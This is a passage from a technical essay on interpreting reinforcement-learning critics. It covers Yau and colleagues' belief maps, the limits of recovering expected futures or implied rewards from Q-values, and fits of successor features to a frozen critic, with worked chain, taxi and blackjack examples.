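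That guarantee doesn't extend to the deep version. For cartpole, its map network has 2 × 2 × 162 = 648 outputs, one for each combination of current action, future action and future cell. As is usual in deep Q-learning, the next-state part of the training target comes from a target network, a copy with older parameters that keeps the target from shifting at every step.

The maps learned by deep networks were fuzzier than those learned in tables. When a reviewer asked what this meant, Yau and colleagues said they suspected two causes. First, each visit is marked by a single 1 among hundreds of zeros, which could make the gradients too small for the network to learn properly. They had seen similar fuzziness in a table with a very low learning rate. Second, poor experiences in the replay buffer can shift what the agent learns, and training on batches makes this worse. They presented the fuzziness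 as another example of the insights their method provides.

If the map is fuzzy because the gradients are too small, the problem is in the map network, and the critic may have learned something much sharper. If the buffer is the cause, the fuzziness could accurately reflect the experience behind the critic's values. This ambiguity would hardly arise with tabular learning, where a slow learning rate would affect the critic and the map equally. With two separate networks, distinguishing the causes would require varying the map network's training while holding the critic fixed, then checking whether the fuzziness went away.

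### Taxi and contrastive maps

The taxi moves around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and drops them at another. The agent loses 1 point per step, so it learns to take a shortest route. There are often several, but the maps usually show only one. Q-learning continues from each state with a single greedy action, so once that action stops changing at a junction, future visits along the other branch gradually disappear from the map. An engineer might conclude that the agent assigns lower values to the other shortest routes, although it assigns them all the same value.

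Yau and colleagues addressed this with contrastive maps, which subtract the row for the best action from the row for the second-best. For example, suppose the taxi is at A in a two-by-two block of squares, with B to its right, C below it and the destination D diagonally opposite. With γ = 0.9, the expected visits to each square are as follows.

| First move | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
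| Right | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Down | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Into a wall, then right | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.729 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives (0, −0.9, 0.9, 0). The routes separate for one square and reach the destination at the same time, so they are equally good. In the taxi experiments, contrasts between the best and second-best actions showed pairs of equally good routes in the same way.

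The contrast with the third row is harder to read. The difference is (0.9, −0.09, 0, −0.081), so B and D show up even though the taxi visits both either way. One reviewer asked why a contrastive map highlighted squares that both routes shared. The authors replied that the taxi reaches those squares at different times and that discounting by 0.9 makes the entries unequal. The paper's main text lists the discount for Q-learning in taxi as 1, but its supplement lists 0.9. The reply only makes sense with the supplement's figure, because with a discount of 1 the difference would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the shared squares would cancel.

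Contrasting two actions also misses later ties. A three-by-three block has six shortest routes between opposite corners, three of which start by going right. The map for "right" shows only one of those three, so the contrast shows only two of the six routes.

The taxi network has 500 outputs, one per state. Tracking every state-action pair, as in cartpole, would take 6 × 6 × 500 = 18,000 outputs. The smaller output doesn't record which action the taxi takes, although the reward partly depends on it. For example, the taxi loses 10 points for trying to pick up a passenger who isn't there.

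The submitted draft also described a bias in the deep taxi agent. A reviewer couldn't find this bias in the figures, and the authors explained that the sentence was left over from an earlier draft with different results. This editing mistake shows how much the findings depend on someone looking at a picture and describing it, because nothing in the procedure would have flagged the description as wrong.

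### What would confirm a map

When a reviewer asked what a belief map adds to a simulation, Yau and colleagues answered with the mistrained blackjack agent, but that case was engineered. The meta-reviewer called the mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment a major assumption, and said the paper should have stated it upfront and tested it in the real world.

The complaint fairly describes the 2020 evidence, but the arithmetic for three hits on 15 gives some reason to expect mismatches wherever an agent learns from a fixed set of records in which some situations are rare. An agent trained on hospital records can't try an untested treatment, and simulating it may not be possible either, since nobody has a perfect simulator of patients. The reviewer suggested building a model from the data instead, which raises the separate question of whether a map fitted afterwards to the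 same buffer would do as well.

Another reviewer asked how anyone could falsify the interpretations of the maps. The reviewer asked whether the researchers could build an agent whose intent they knew in advance and check the map against it, or use what a map revealed to change the agent's behaviour. In reply, the researchers pointed to the mistrained agent, and to the theorem as proof that the maps are consistent with what the agent expects.

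The mistrained agent partly meets the known-intent test. The experimenters have the buffer, so they can count how often hitting on 15 led to each total and compare the counts with the map. The theorem is a weaker answer than it sounds, because it establishes only that H and Q share a history, and calling that history an intention is an interpretation. Editing H directly wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, since the agent never uses it. But one could intervene by adding a fair sample of hits on 15 to the buffer, retraining, and seeing whether the agent stops sticking early. If it did, the map would have correctly identified the cause of the behaviour. The authors didn't report such an experiment.

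The same reviewer asked why the maps track future states instead of future actions. The authors replied that their method could easily do either, but a count of actions would show only how often the taxi moves in each direction or how many times a blackjack player hits. They also said that the maps explain one decision at a time and are meant for people who build reinforcement learning agents. They ran no user study with these developers, so it is still unknown whether the maps help anyone debug an agent.

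### Larger environments

One reviewer asked to see the method in a large state space. The authors suggested replacing states with human concepts, but said this would take significant further work.

Yau took up that work in a doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey. The thesis first replaces the columns for states with columns for hand-made concepts that are meaningful in a given environment. For taxi, one might choose "passenger aboard" and "at the destination". Mathematically, these are successor features with hand-picked features, so, as noted earlier, the product equals the critic's value only if the concepts account for every reward. Taxi's penalty of 1 point per step would need a column that counts steps, which is easy to forget because a person wouldn't think of it as a concept.

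According to Yau, concepts drastically reduce the resources needed, but choosing them requires expert knowledge of each environment. The last part of the thesis therefore replaces hand-made concepts with automatically detected symmetries. In cartpole, an obvious symmetry is that a pole falling left mirrors a pole falling right. Merging each state with its mirror image would roughly halve the number of columns. But the map would no longer show whether the cart is heading left or right, so a symmetry that doesn't harm reward prediction can still remove information the reader wanted.

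Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, also let the user group the states, but they give each group its own critic. Their test problem is placing power-supply cars in three areas before an outage. There are 125,240 possible combinations of damage, which they sort into four types of accident. The critic for type k learns only from transitions in which that type happened:

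$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\middle|\, \text{accident of type } k\right]$$

The Q on the right is the original agent's. If each critic used its own estimate there, its values would be calculated as if the same type of accident kept happening forever. The average of the four values, weighted by the probabilities of the accidents, should equal the original Q-value. Tsuchiya and colleagues compared the averages for three allocations of cars.

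| Cars in areas 1, 2 and 3 | Original critic | Average of the four critics |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 1.3614 | 1.4098 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 1.3610 | 1.3890 |
| 20, 10, 15 | 1.2453 | 1.3562 |

The agent chose the first allocation. The breakdown shows the trade-off sensibly, since 20 cars in area 1 would cover the worst accident there but leave another area exposed. Tsuchiya and colleagues report the 3.5% gap in the first row as evidence that the critics have converged, though the gap in the third row is almost 9%. Both columns rank the allocations in the same order. But the original critic's value for the first allocation is only 0.0004 higher than its value for the second, and it differs from the four critics' average for the first by 0.048, over a hundred times as much. With an error that large, the breakdown can't establish why the critic rated one allocation above the other.

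Training took 107.1 seconds with the four critics and 19.5 without them, since each critic takes about as long to train as the agent. The method also groups only the next event, whereas a belief map counts visits over the whole future, so the method couldn't show the taxi's route.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), by Towers, Du and colleagues, says that nobody had shown that either of these decompositions by state scales to complex environments. No such test of full belief maps seems to have appeared by October 2026. Towers and colleagues split the value by time instead, with one output for the reward expected at each of the next N steps and one for everything later. The number of outputs therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, and they got the method working on Atari games. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning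 via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits by time, but applies the idea to general value functions, so the expected outcomes at each step don't have to be rewards. For the chain of start, key and goal, splitting the reward by time gives (0, 0, 0.81). This shows that the reward is two steps away, but a route to the goal that avoided the key would give the same three numbers.

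## What cannot be recovered from the critic's values alone

Yau and colleagues built the belief map during training because they thought it was impossible to get one later. In their abstract they claim that no general method can produce such an explanation for a conventionally trained agent after the fact. The theorem behind this statement concerns environments with several optimal policies, and its proof uses one small example.

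### Two branches worth the same

An agent in state s₀ goes left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. The two branches share no states, and each has value 2. Without discounting, the value of s₀ is 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 for any p, but the expected visits to the two branches are p and 1 − p. V(s₀) alone therefore doesn't determine the expected visits.

The proof uses only the value of s₀. A Q-table has separate entries for left and right, but both are 2, so the table doesn't determine which action the agent takes. If the right branch were worth 1.9, the greedy action would be left and this particular ambiguity would disappear. But ties are common in hand-designed tasks such as taxi, which has equally short routes.

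One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, questioned how far the theorem reaches. The reviewer thought the proof gave a single counterexample, which shows that recovery is not always possible, rather than that it never is. That seems right. A general method has to work in every environment, so one failure is enough to refute it, but the failure implies nothing about a given critic. (The reviewer added that even the weaker reading casts doubt on the usefulness of post hoc explanations.)

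Sometimes a value alone shows whether the outcomes it averages are wins or losses. For example, the blackjack agent's few recorded hits on 15 all went bust, so the critic's value for hitting is −1. No outcome in blackjack is worth less than −1, so the average can be −1 only if every outcome in it is a loss. Anyone who knows the rules could work this out without a belief map, but they couldn't tell going bust from losing to the dealer, since both are worth −1. Values in the middle of the range, such as −0.5, are ambiguous.

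### The same value from different odds

Tied actions aren't needed for the ambiguity. Suppose the agent has only one action, which ends the episode in state A, B or C, with rewards of 5, 10 and 0. If the action always leads to A, its value is 5. If it leads to B or C with equal probability, its value is also 5. More generally, the value is 5 whenever B and C are equally likely:

$$5(1-2q) + 10q + 0q = 5 \quad\text{for any } q \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

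B and C each have probability q. Knowing the rewards and the full value table doesn't help determine q, because the value of reaching each of A, B and C doesn't change with q. Knowing the policy doesn't help either, because the agent has no choice to make.

Some critics learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. Towers and colleagues contrast their method with one of these, C51. Such a critic would distinguish the certain 5 from the gamble, but it would not help in the two-branch example, where the return is 2 either way.

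*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) gives a general account of this ambiguity. Two models of an environment are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. The certain 5 and the gamble are value equivalent for the reward above. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. In the example, one more reward function is enough. If a second critic learns the value of the same action with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for everything else, that value is q.

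Towers and colleagues also state that nobody can recover the sequence of expected rewards over time from a Q-value. They don't prove this separately, but it follows because many sequences have the same sum. In their illustration, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. The totals, which are the drone's two Q-values, are 3.26 and 3.52. They would be equal if the treasure were worth 4.327 points.

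The sequence of expected rewards and the belief map also leave out different things. The certain 5 and the gamble have the same expected reward at the same step, so the sequence can't distinguish them, but a map of visits to A, B and C can. With γ = 0.9, a map entry of 0.81 could be a certain visit in two steps or a 90% chance of a visit in one. The sequence would distinguish these cases if the state carried a reward.

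### Reading the route from the values

With some extra knowledge, the values can reveal a great deal. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, considers an environment without randomness in which the rewards and the discount factor are known. The Bellman equation then gives the value of the next state:

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

If no two states have the same value, we can identify the next state by looking up its value in the table. In the chain of start, key and goal, the start's value is 0.81 and its reward is 0, so the next state must have a value of 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9 and is therefore the key. The state after the key must have a value of 1, so it is the goal. The critic never stored this route, but anyone with the three values, the rewards and γ can reconstruct it and the full row (1, 0.9, 0.81).

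If we add a fourth state, a window, that is also one step from the goal, its value is 0.9 too, so the start's successor could be either the key or the window. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, describe the same problem in mazes, where all squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value. Adamczyk suggests narrowing the candidates to states near the current one, which would work here if the window were on the far side of the room.

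Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without randomness, a single reward function is enough for almost every choice of rewards. Here "almost every" means that ties would have probability zero if the rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range. But people usually choose rewards that produce ties, such as giving 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, or subtracting 1 for each step. Adamczyk's test, which identified every next state in a five-by-five grid when the values were precise enough, largely avoided this problem by using random rewards.

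Letcher and colleagues propose adding a little noise to the rewards before training. A bonus of 0.01 at the window would raise its value to 0.91 and distinguish it from the key. But an agent that can reach both would then have a reason to prefer the window, so the noise can change the behaviour that someone wanted to explain.

Recovering random transitions requires values for more reward functions. Letcher and colleagues show that as many reward functions as there are states are enough, again for almost every choice of rewards. If each action has only a few possible next states, and these are known, fewer are needed: N − 1 reward functions are enough for N possible next states, which matches the two needed for A, B and C. Adamczyk also suggests combining the values of different policies or discount factors. Letcher and colleagues prove that this can't replace extra rewards in general, because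 in some environments the values for every policy and discount factor under any single reward function still leave the transitions undetermined.

They also tested recovery on trained agents with P-learning, which holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the Bellman equation holds as nearly as possible. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, they trained agents on only four target positions, far fewer than their theorems for continuous environments require. The Q-values were only coarsely right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as optimal ones on new goals, including reaching a chosen velocity.

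This result is strong evidence that values can sometimes reveal what lies ahead, but weaker evidence about what the agent expects. Letcher and colleagues call a model that satisfies the Bellman equation "(one possible) subjective belief of the agent", and the qualification matters for a half-trained critic. After three episodes with a learning rate of 0.5, the chain's values were 0.10125, 0.45 and 0.875. The start's successor should then have a value of 0.10125 / 0.9 = 0.1125, and the closest match in the table is the start itself. A model in which the agent stays at the start about 97% of the time and otherwise moves to the key would make the start's value exactly right. But the agent never stayed at the start. The belief map shows that the start's value is low because bootstrapping had barely carried the reward back to it.

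In the chain, looking up the nearest value gives the right route from the ninth episode onwards. Adamczyk's theorem guarantees success once every value is within about 0.021 of the truth, which takes twelve episodes. By then the method recovers the environment's real transitions, so it still doesn't describe the experience that produced the values.

### What each kind of access allows

An explainer who has more than the values can recover more.

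| What the explainer has | What it determines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's values only | No unique map, except in special cases such as a value at the edge of the possible range | The route, the odds and the training history |
| Values, rewards and γ, in an environment without randomness where no two states have the same value | The next state for each action, and so the greedy route | The training history |
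| Values and policies for at least as many known reward functions as there are states | The transition probabilities, for almost every choice of rewards | The training history |
| Values, the environment's dynamics and the tie-breaking rule | The greedy policy's exact occupancies | The training history |
| The full training log of a tabular critic | The belief map, exactly | Nothing about the map |
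| A neural critic's weights | An empirical question | Whether the network represents future states at all |

**Dynamics and the tie-breaking rule.** In the two-branch example, the explainer needs to know what the program does when two actions have the same value. Many programs take whichever comes first in the list. If that is "left", the greedy policy always goes left, and the expected visits are 1 and 0. In general, the Q-table and the tie-breaking rule give the policy, the policy and the dynamics give the transition matrix P, and (I − γP)⁻¹ gives the occupancies. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the calculation uses information that the proof leaves out.

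Without known dynamics, an explainer can estimate the same quantities from samples. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* tests this on a version of taxi with limited fuel and random traffic. The researchers trained a policy, then separate predictors for events such as picking up the passenger or running out of fuel. They had built the environment, so they could compare the predictions with the exact probabilities. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, but the worst single errors were much larger, up to about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't.

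These predictors showed that the taxi usually goes straight for the passenger with 10 units of fuel and refuels first with 9. They couldn't show which training episodes produced this threshold. The predictors' errors were mostly underestimates, which the researchers attributed partly to starting them at zero. Someone explaining the critic could therefore mistake a low number caused by the predictor's own training for pessimism in the critic.

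Perfect occupancies can differ from the belief map even when the critic's values are exactly right. Suppose an entrance leads to the junction at s₀, and for most of training the right branch has its correct value of 2 while the left is still at 1.5. The entrance's row in the belief map has 1 visit to the right branch and 0 to the left. When the left branch also reaches 2, the tie-breaking rule makes left the greedy action. If training ends after one more update of the entrance with a learning rate of 0.5, its row has half a visit to each branch, although the greedy policy always goes left. The entrance's value was 2 both before and after the switch, so neither the final Q-table nor a Bellman residual shows that half of that value came from the right branch.

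The training log of a tabular critic contains the information needed to reconstruct its belief map, H. Each update to H requires the state, the action, the next state, the greedy action, the learning rate and γ. A program that reruns the Q-updates from the log obtains the greedy action at each step and can update H alongside. Because H has no effect on the agent, the replayed map is identical to the one that Yau and colleagues would have obtained during training.

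The log must include the initial Q-values, the learning rates, the tie-breaking rule and every transition in the order the critic used it. An agent with a replay buffer may use a transition many times or not at all, so a recording of its episodes isn't enough. For double Q-learning, the log must also include the coin flips that decided which table to update. Replaying a complete log should produce the same Q-table as the original run, so if the tables differ, something is missing from the log.

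Replay can use less memory than Yau and colleagues' procedure. Each column of H depends only on earlier entries in the same column, so an explainer can compute one column at a time. For taxi, this takes 3,000 entries in memory instead of nine million. Developers can also choose which states to examine after seeing the agent misbehave, and replay the log for only those states.

The belief map can sometimes be recovered without a full log. If the critic learns only from a fixed buffer and trains with a shrinking learning rate until its values settle, its Q-values are correct for an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the buffer. If no actions tie for the highest value, the belief map settles on the greedy policy's occupancies in that environment, so anyone with the buffer can calculate them directly. For the mistrained blackjack agent, a model built from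 the buffer would also predict that it is certain to bust. Building a model from the data, which a NeurIPS reviewer asked about, is therefore a good alternative in this case. It stops working if training ends early or the buffer changes during training, because the result then depends on the order of the updates.

The theorem considers only the values a critic outputs. A neural network critic also has weights and internal activations, which may contain information about future states that its values do not. Neither the two-branch example nor a replayed log can show whether they do. A developer with the random seeds and the same software might reproduce a deep critic's training exactly, but the consistency theorem still wouldn't apply to a map network trained alongside it.

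### Who is affected

The theorem matters most to an outside auditor who receives a finished critic and wants a map that is true to its history. In general, the auditor can't recover one, even with a perfect simulator, as the entrance example shows. The developers who trained the critic can recover one even after training, if the critic is tabular and they kept the log, so the auditor's obstacle is missing information.

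In the two-branch example, every split between left and right gives a map that reproduces the value of 2, so an auditor who has only the values cannot tell which map matches the policy. An auditor who can also run the agent can find out by counting its visits.

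## Fitting successor features to a frozen critic

When there are too many states to count visits to each one, an auditor can learn successor features instead, even after the critic has finished training. These features describe what the final policy leads to. How much they explain about the critic depends on where the weights come from.

### The procedure

Let $Q_c(s,a)$ be the output of the trained critic. The fit has seven steps.

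1. Freeze the critic, so that $Q_c$ stays the same throughout.
2. Fix the policy π. For a Q-learning critic, π takes the action with the highest $Q_c$, with exploration switched off.
3. Gather transitions (state, action, reward and next state), either from new episodes or from the replay buffer used in training.
4. Choose the features φ(s, a) and freeze them too.
5. Learn ψ. For each transition, move ψ(s, a) towards φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, π(s′)), leaving out the second term if the episode ends there.
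6. Choose the weights w by regression, either on the recorded rewards or on the critic's output.
7. Compare ψ(s, a)·w with $Q_c(s,a)$ on states held back from the fit.

If the critic outputs V, then φ and ψ depend on the state alone and π is the separate actor.

The critic affects the successor features ψ only through the greedy action in step 5. With a separate actor it has no effect on them, so two critics trained beside the same actor would get identical successor features even if one of them were badly wrong. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that ψ doesn't depend on the rewards either. Everything specific to the critic's values is in the weights or appears as a mismatch in step 7.

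**Features.** Except in the smallest environments, someone has to choose φ. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) tests ten choices, including random features, autoencoders and spectral decompositions of the transition matrix. These features are meant for control, and a reader would be unable to interpret most of the resulting columns.

Some environments come with named features. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) work with simulated robots whose reward is a weighted sum of forward motion, control cost and a bonus for staying alive. With those three terms as features, the reward is exactly linear and nobody has to estimate the weights. But the three totals don't show what route the robot takes. Hossain and colleagues used successor features as one baseline for steering a frozen actor towards new goals, not to explain a critic, and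 found them competitive in some conditions.

**Learning ψ.** In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) train a navigation agent with successor features from scratch. They compute the targets with older copies of their networks, scale every feature vector to length 1, and freeze the feature network φ partway through so that the successor network's inputs stop changing. A post hoc fit can use the same targets and scaling, and can freeze φ from the start.

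Bootstrapping is riskier near walls. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) uses a labyrinth with the agent's two coordinates as features, so ψ gives the agent's discounted average position. Two points on opposite sides of a wall should have very different successor features, but a network tends to give nearby points similar outputs, and bootstrapping then passes the error to other states. The paper calls this leakage and avoids it by learning ψ from complete episodes. Those episodes have to come from π, whereas step 5 can use another policy's transitions because it takes the next action from π.

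### Weights from the real rewards

The obvious choice for w is the vector that best predicts the recorded rewards from the features. Ordinary least squares has a closed form,

$$w = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$$

which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use to adapt an agent to a new task. Rare rewards need some care. Girstl and colleagues draw 20% of their training samples in a way that favours unusual rewards and costs. If the features can express the reward exactly, the sampling doesn't affect the best w. Otherwise it decides which rewards the regression gets wrong.

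Suppose the features, the data and the fit are all perfect. Then ψ·w is the true value of the policy, $Q_\pi$, and it will differ from $Q_c$ wherever the critic is wrong. The size of the difference follows from the Bellman residual. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under π, and let $M = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ as before. The residual is

$$\delta = r + \gamma P Q_c - Q_c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = (I-\gamma P)\,Q_c + \delta$$

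Multiplying both sides by M turns the left-hand side into $Q_\pi$ and gives

$$Q_\pi - Q_c = M\delta$$

The gap at a state is therefore the sum of the residuals ahead, each weighted by how often the policy goes there. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove the same identity in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, with the signs reversed because they subtract in the other order.

After three episodes on the chain with a learning rate of 0.5, the critic's values are 0.10125 at the start, 0.45 at the key and 0.875 at the goal. The residuals at those states are 0.30375, 0.3375 and 0.125. Their weighted sum, using the start's row (1, 0.9, 0.81) as weights, is 0.70875, which is the difference between the start's true value of 0.81 and the critic's 0.10125.

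Small residuals can add up to a large gap. With γ = 0.99, each row of M sums to 100 in a task that never ends, so a residual of 0.01 everywhere puts the critic off by 1. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, at this discount, an average absolute residual of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. The value error depends on the signs of the residuals, because residuals of the same sign accumulate while those of opposite sign cancel.

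**The fit's own errors.** A real fit adds two more terms. Let $e = r - \phi\cdot\hat w$ be the part of the reward that the regression misses, and let η be the error in the learned successor features, $\hat\psi$. Then the mismatch in step 7 is

$$\hat\psi\cdot\hat w - Q_c \;=\; M\delta \;-\; Me \;+\; \eta\cdot\hat w$$

The first term is the critic's disagreement with the real rewards and transitions. The other two are the auditor's mistakes, and they can hide that disagreement. Suppose the auditor of the half-trained chain leaves out the goal and uses "being at the key" as the only feature. No reward arrives at the key, so the regression sets that feature's weight to zero and the product is 0 everywhere. At the start, the product is only 0.10125 away from the critic's value, while a perfect fit is 0.70875 away, so the bad fit looks seven times better.

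The auditor can measure the terms separately. Predicting rewards on held-back transitions gives e. Running π from held-back states and summing the discounted features checks ψ without using the weights. Averaging the returns from those runs and subtracting $Q_c$ gives Mδ without using any features.

Passing the reward check is weak evidence that ψ is accurate. Sun and colleagues compared versions of HILP, a method that learns features and successor features without rewards, on a task where a simulated walker must stand. With joint positions and similar readings as input, both the predicted rewards and the predicted values rose with the actual return. With images as input, the reward predictions were still good, but the value predictions followed the return much less closely. They also bound how far the estimated value of the resulting policy can fall from the optimum. At γ = 0.99, the bound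 is 300 times the largest error in ψ, multiplied by the size of the weights. This is a worst case, but it explains why a ψ that looks accurate can still give poor values.

**Coverage.** Each component of ψ is a value function for one feature, so evidence about evaluating a fixed policy applies to it directly. Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated expert policies for five simulated robots, using data gathered by the same policies with increasing amounts of noise. They compared fitted Q-evaluation, which step 5 resembles, with Bellman residual minimisation. Fitted Q-evaluation moves each estimate towards a target that stays fixed for a while. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to shrink the difference between them. Errors are given as fractions of the average true value.

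| | Value error, data from the policy itself | Value error, noisiest data | Mean squared residual, noisiest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | up to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 35 to 484 |
| Residual minimisation | up to 0.16 | 0.43 to 0.63 | 0.07 to 0.35 |

On the noisiest data, the method with tiny residuals had the larger value errors on every robot, so an auditor who judged ψ by its training loss would pick the worse fit.

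Missing transitions cause much of this. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the policy can reach a state-action pair that is not in the data, a wrong value function can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on all the data. In the chain, suppose the recordings include the moves from start to key and from key to goal but nothing after that. An auditor's network could output 5 expected visits for the goal's own entry, 4.5 for the key's and 4.05 for the start's, with no error on either recorded move.

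Hossain and colleagues nudged a frozen actor in whatever direction raised a value function fitted to recorded data. In 7 of 12 conditions, the actor's return fell by more than 100 points. Their explanation is that the value function was reliable near the data, and the nudges pushed the actor away from that data.

### Weights from the critic's output

The second choice for w ignores the rewards and fits the critic. The auditor regresses $Q_c$ on ψ and takes whatever weights bring the product closest. With one feature per state-action pair, ψ is M and the match is exact:

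$$w = M^{-1}Q_c = Q_c - \gamma P Q_c = r - \delta$$

These weights are the implied reward, the reward under which the critic would be exactly right. The last equality follows from the definition of δ and means that the implied reward is the real reward minus the residual, so the critic's errors look like rewards. For the half-trained chain, the implied reward is −0.30375 at the start, −0.3375 at the key and 0.875 at the goal. The chain has no penalties on the way to the goal. The negative numbers appear only because the goal's reward hasn't fully reached those states yet, but a reader would conclude from them that the agent expects penalties.

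The product now equals the critic's value by construction, so the comparison in step 7 tests nothing, and even a critic filled with random numbers would pass it.

Research on learning rewards from people uses the same formula for a different purpose. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, train a Q-function directly on human comparisons of behaviour and compute the reward from it, so they don't need to train a reward model. They prove that for a fixed policy each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. This is because I − γP is invertible whenever γ is below 1, as *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states in matrix form. For a greedy agent, *LS-IQ* (2023) uses the version of the formula that subtracts γ times the expected highest next value.

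The phrase "for a fixed policy" matters because the reward implied by the critic's values depends on the policy. Suppose an entrance leads to a junction where going left has value 1 and going right has value 0, and the critic gives the entrance 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward at the entrance is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 under the greedy policy, but 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under a policy that tosses a coin at the junction. An auditor who leaves exploration on will therefore infer a reward at the entrance when there is none.

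**When the data leave it open.** The one-to-one result assumes that the auditor knows every transition and has the critic's value for every pair. Suppose instead that the regression uses only the start state of the fully trained chain. There is one equation,

$$w_{\text{start}} + 0.9\,w_{\text{key}} + 0.81\,w_{\text{goal}} = 0.81$$

A single reward of 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at the key, or 1 at the goal would reproduce the critic's value for the start. When several solutions fit equally well, regression software often chooses the one with the smallest weights. Here those are about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27, which puts a small reward in every state. These weights also match the critic's value for the start exactly, but all three differ from the true rewards.

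Hejna and Sadigh face a related difficulty, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour people prefer. They make the answer unique by penalising large implied rewards. An auditor who used such a penalty would be settling the question by assumption. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) face a similar problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, because requiring one reward to correlate with another under a reference policy doesn't restrict the first reward where that policy never goes.

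**Noise.** Taking the difference of two nearby values magnifies small errors in them. If an agent receives 0.01 per step forever and γ = 0.99, every value should be 1. An error of +2% at one state and −2% at the next makes the implied reward for that step about 0.05, five times the real one. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) computes $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for each recorded transition, clips extreme results, and trains a network on them. Fitting the network averages out some of the noise, but if clipping changes any results, the recovered reward no longer reproduces the critic.

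The rewards implied by a Q-function can be accurate. *IQ-Learn* (2021) learns a Q-function from demonstrations and recovers the reward from it. With ten expert demonstrations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered totals per episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the real ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for two other methods. However, an explanation of a critic has to assign rewards to the right steps, and totals don't test this because crediting a reward to the wrong step of an episode leaves the total unchanged.

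### After the goal's reward disappears

The fully trained chain has values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the start, key and goal, and a learning rate of 1. After we remove the reward at the goal, the agent keeps updating each state as it leaves it. In the first episode, the start's update uses the key's old value and the key's update uses the goal's old value, so only the goal's value changes. A critic frozen after this episode has values of 0.81, 0.9 and 0.

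Real rewards are now zero everywhere, so the first kind of fit gives the start a value of 0, while the critic gives it 0.81. The second kind gives an implied reward of 0.9 at the key and 0 elsewhere, which reproduces all three of the critic's values. We can continue training for two more episodes to see what happens to the implied reward.

| Episodes since the change | Critic's values (start, key, goal) | Implied reward (start, key, goal) |
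|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

After one episode, the critic has the same values as a fully trained critic in an environment that gives a reward of 0.9 at the key. If a side door at the start led to a state with value 0.5, the greedy agent would ignore the door and walk to the key, just as it would if the key gave a reward. So "the key is worth 0.9" correctly summarises the agent's present choices between these states.

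The implied reward of 0.9 is left over from the goal's old reward. It doesn't show that the agent was rewarded for the key, or that training has given it a lasting goal of reaching keys. A belief map with separate columns for each reward received, as described earlier, would list the start's 0.81 under visits to the goal that gave a reward of 1. The critic's values after one episode don't contain that information, and a critic trained on a real reward at the key would have the same values. More training would distinguish the two cases, because a real reward would stay at the key, while this implied reward moves back to the start and then vanishes. An auditor with two saved copies of the critic can compare their implied rewards without training anything.

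An auditor who knows the real rewards can avoid the confusion by separating the two parts of the implied reward. Since $Q_c = Mr - M\delta$, the start's value of 0.81 consists of 0 from rewards and 0.81 from a residual of −0.9 at the key. This breakdown is as exact as the implied reward, and it identifies the 0.9 as a mismatch between the critic and its environment. It doesn't explain how the mismatch arose. That requires the training history or, if it is unavailable, a test that changes the rewards and measures how the critic responds.

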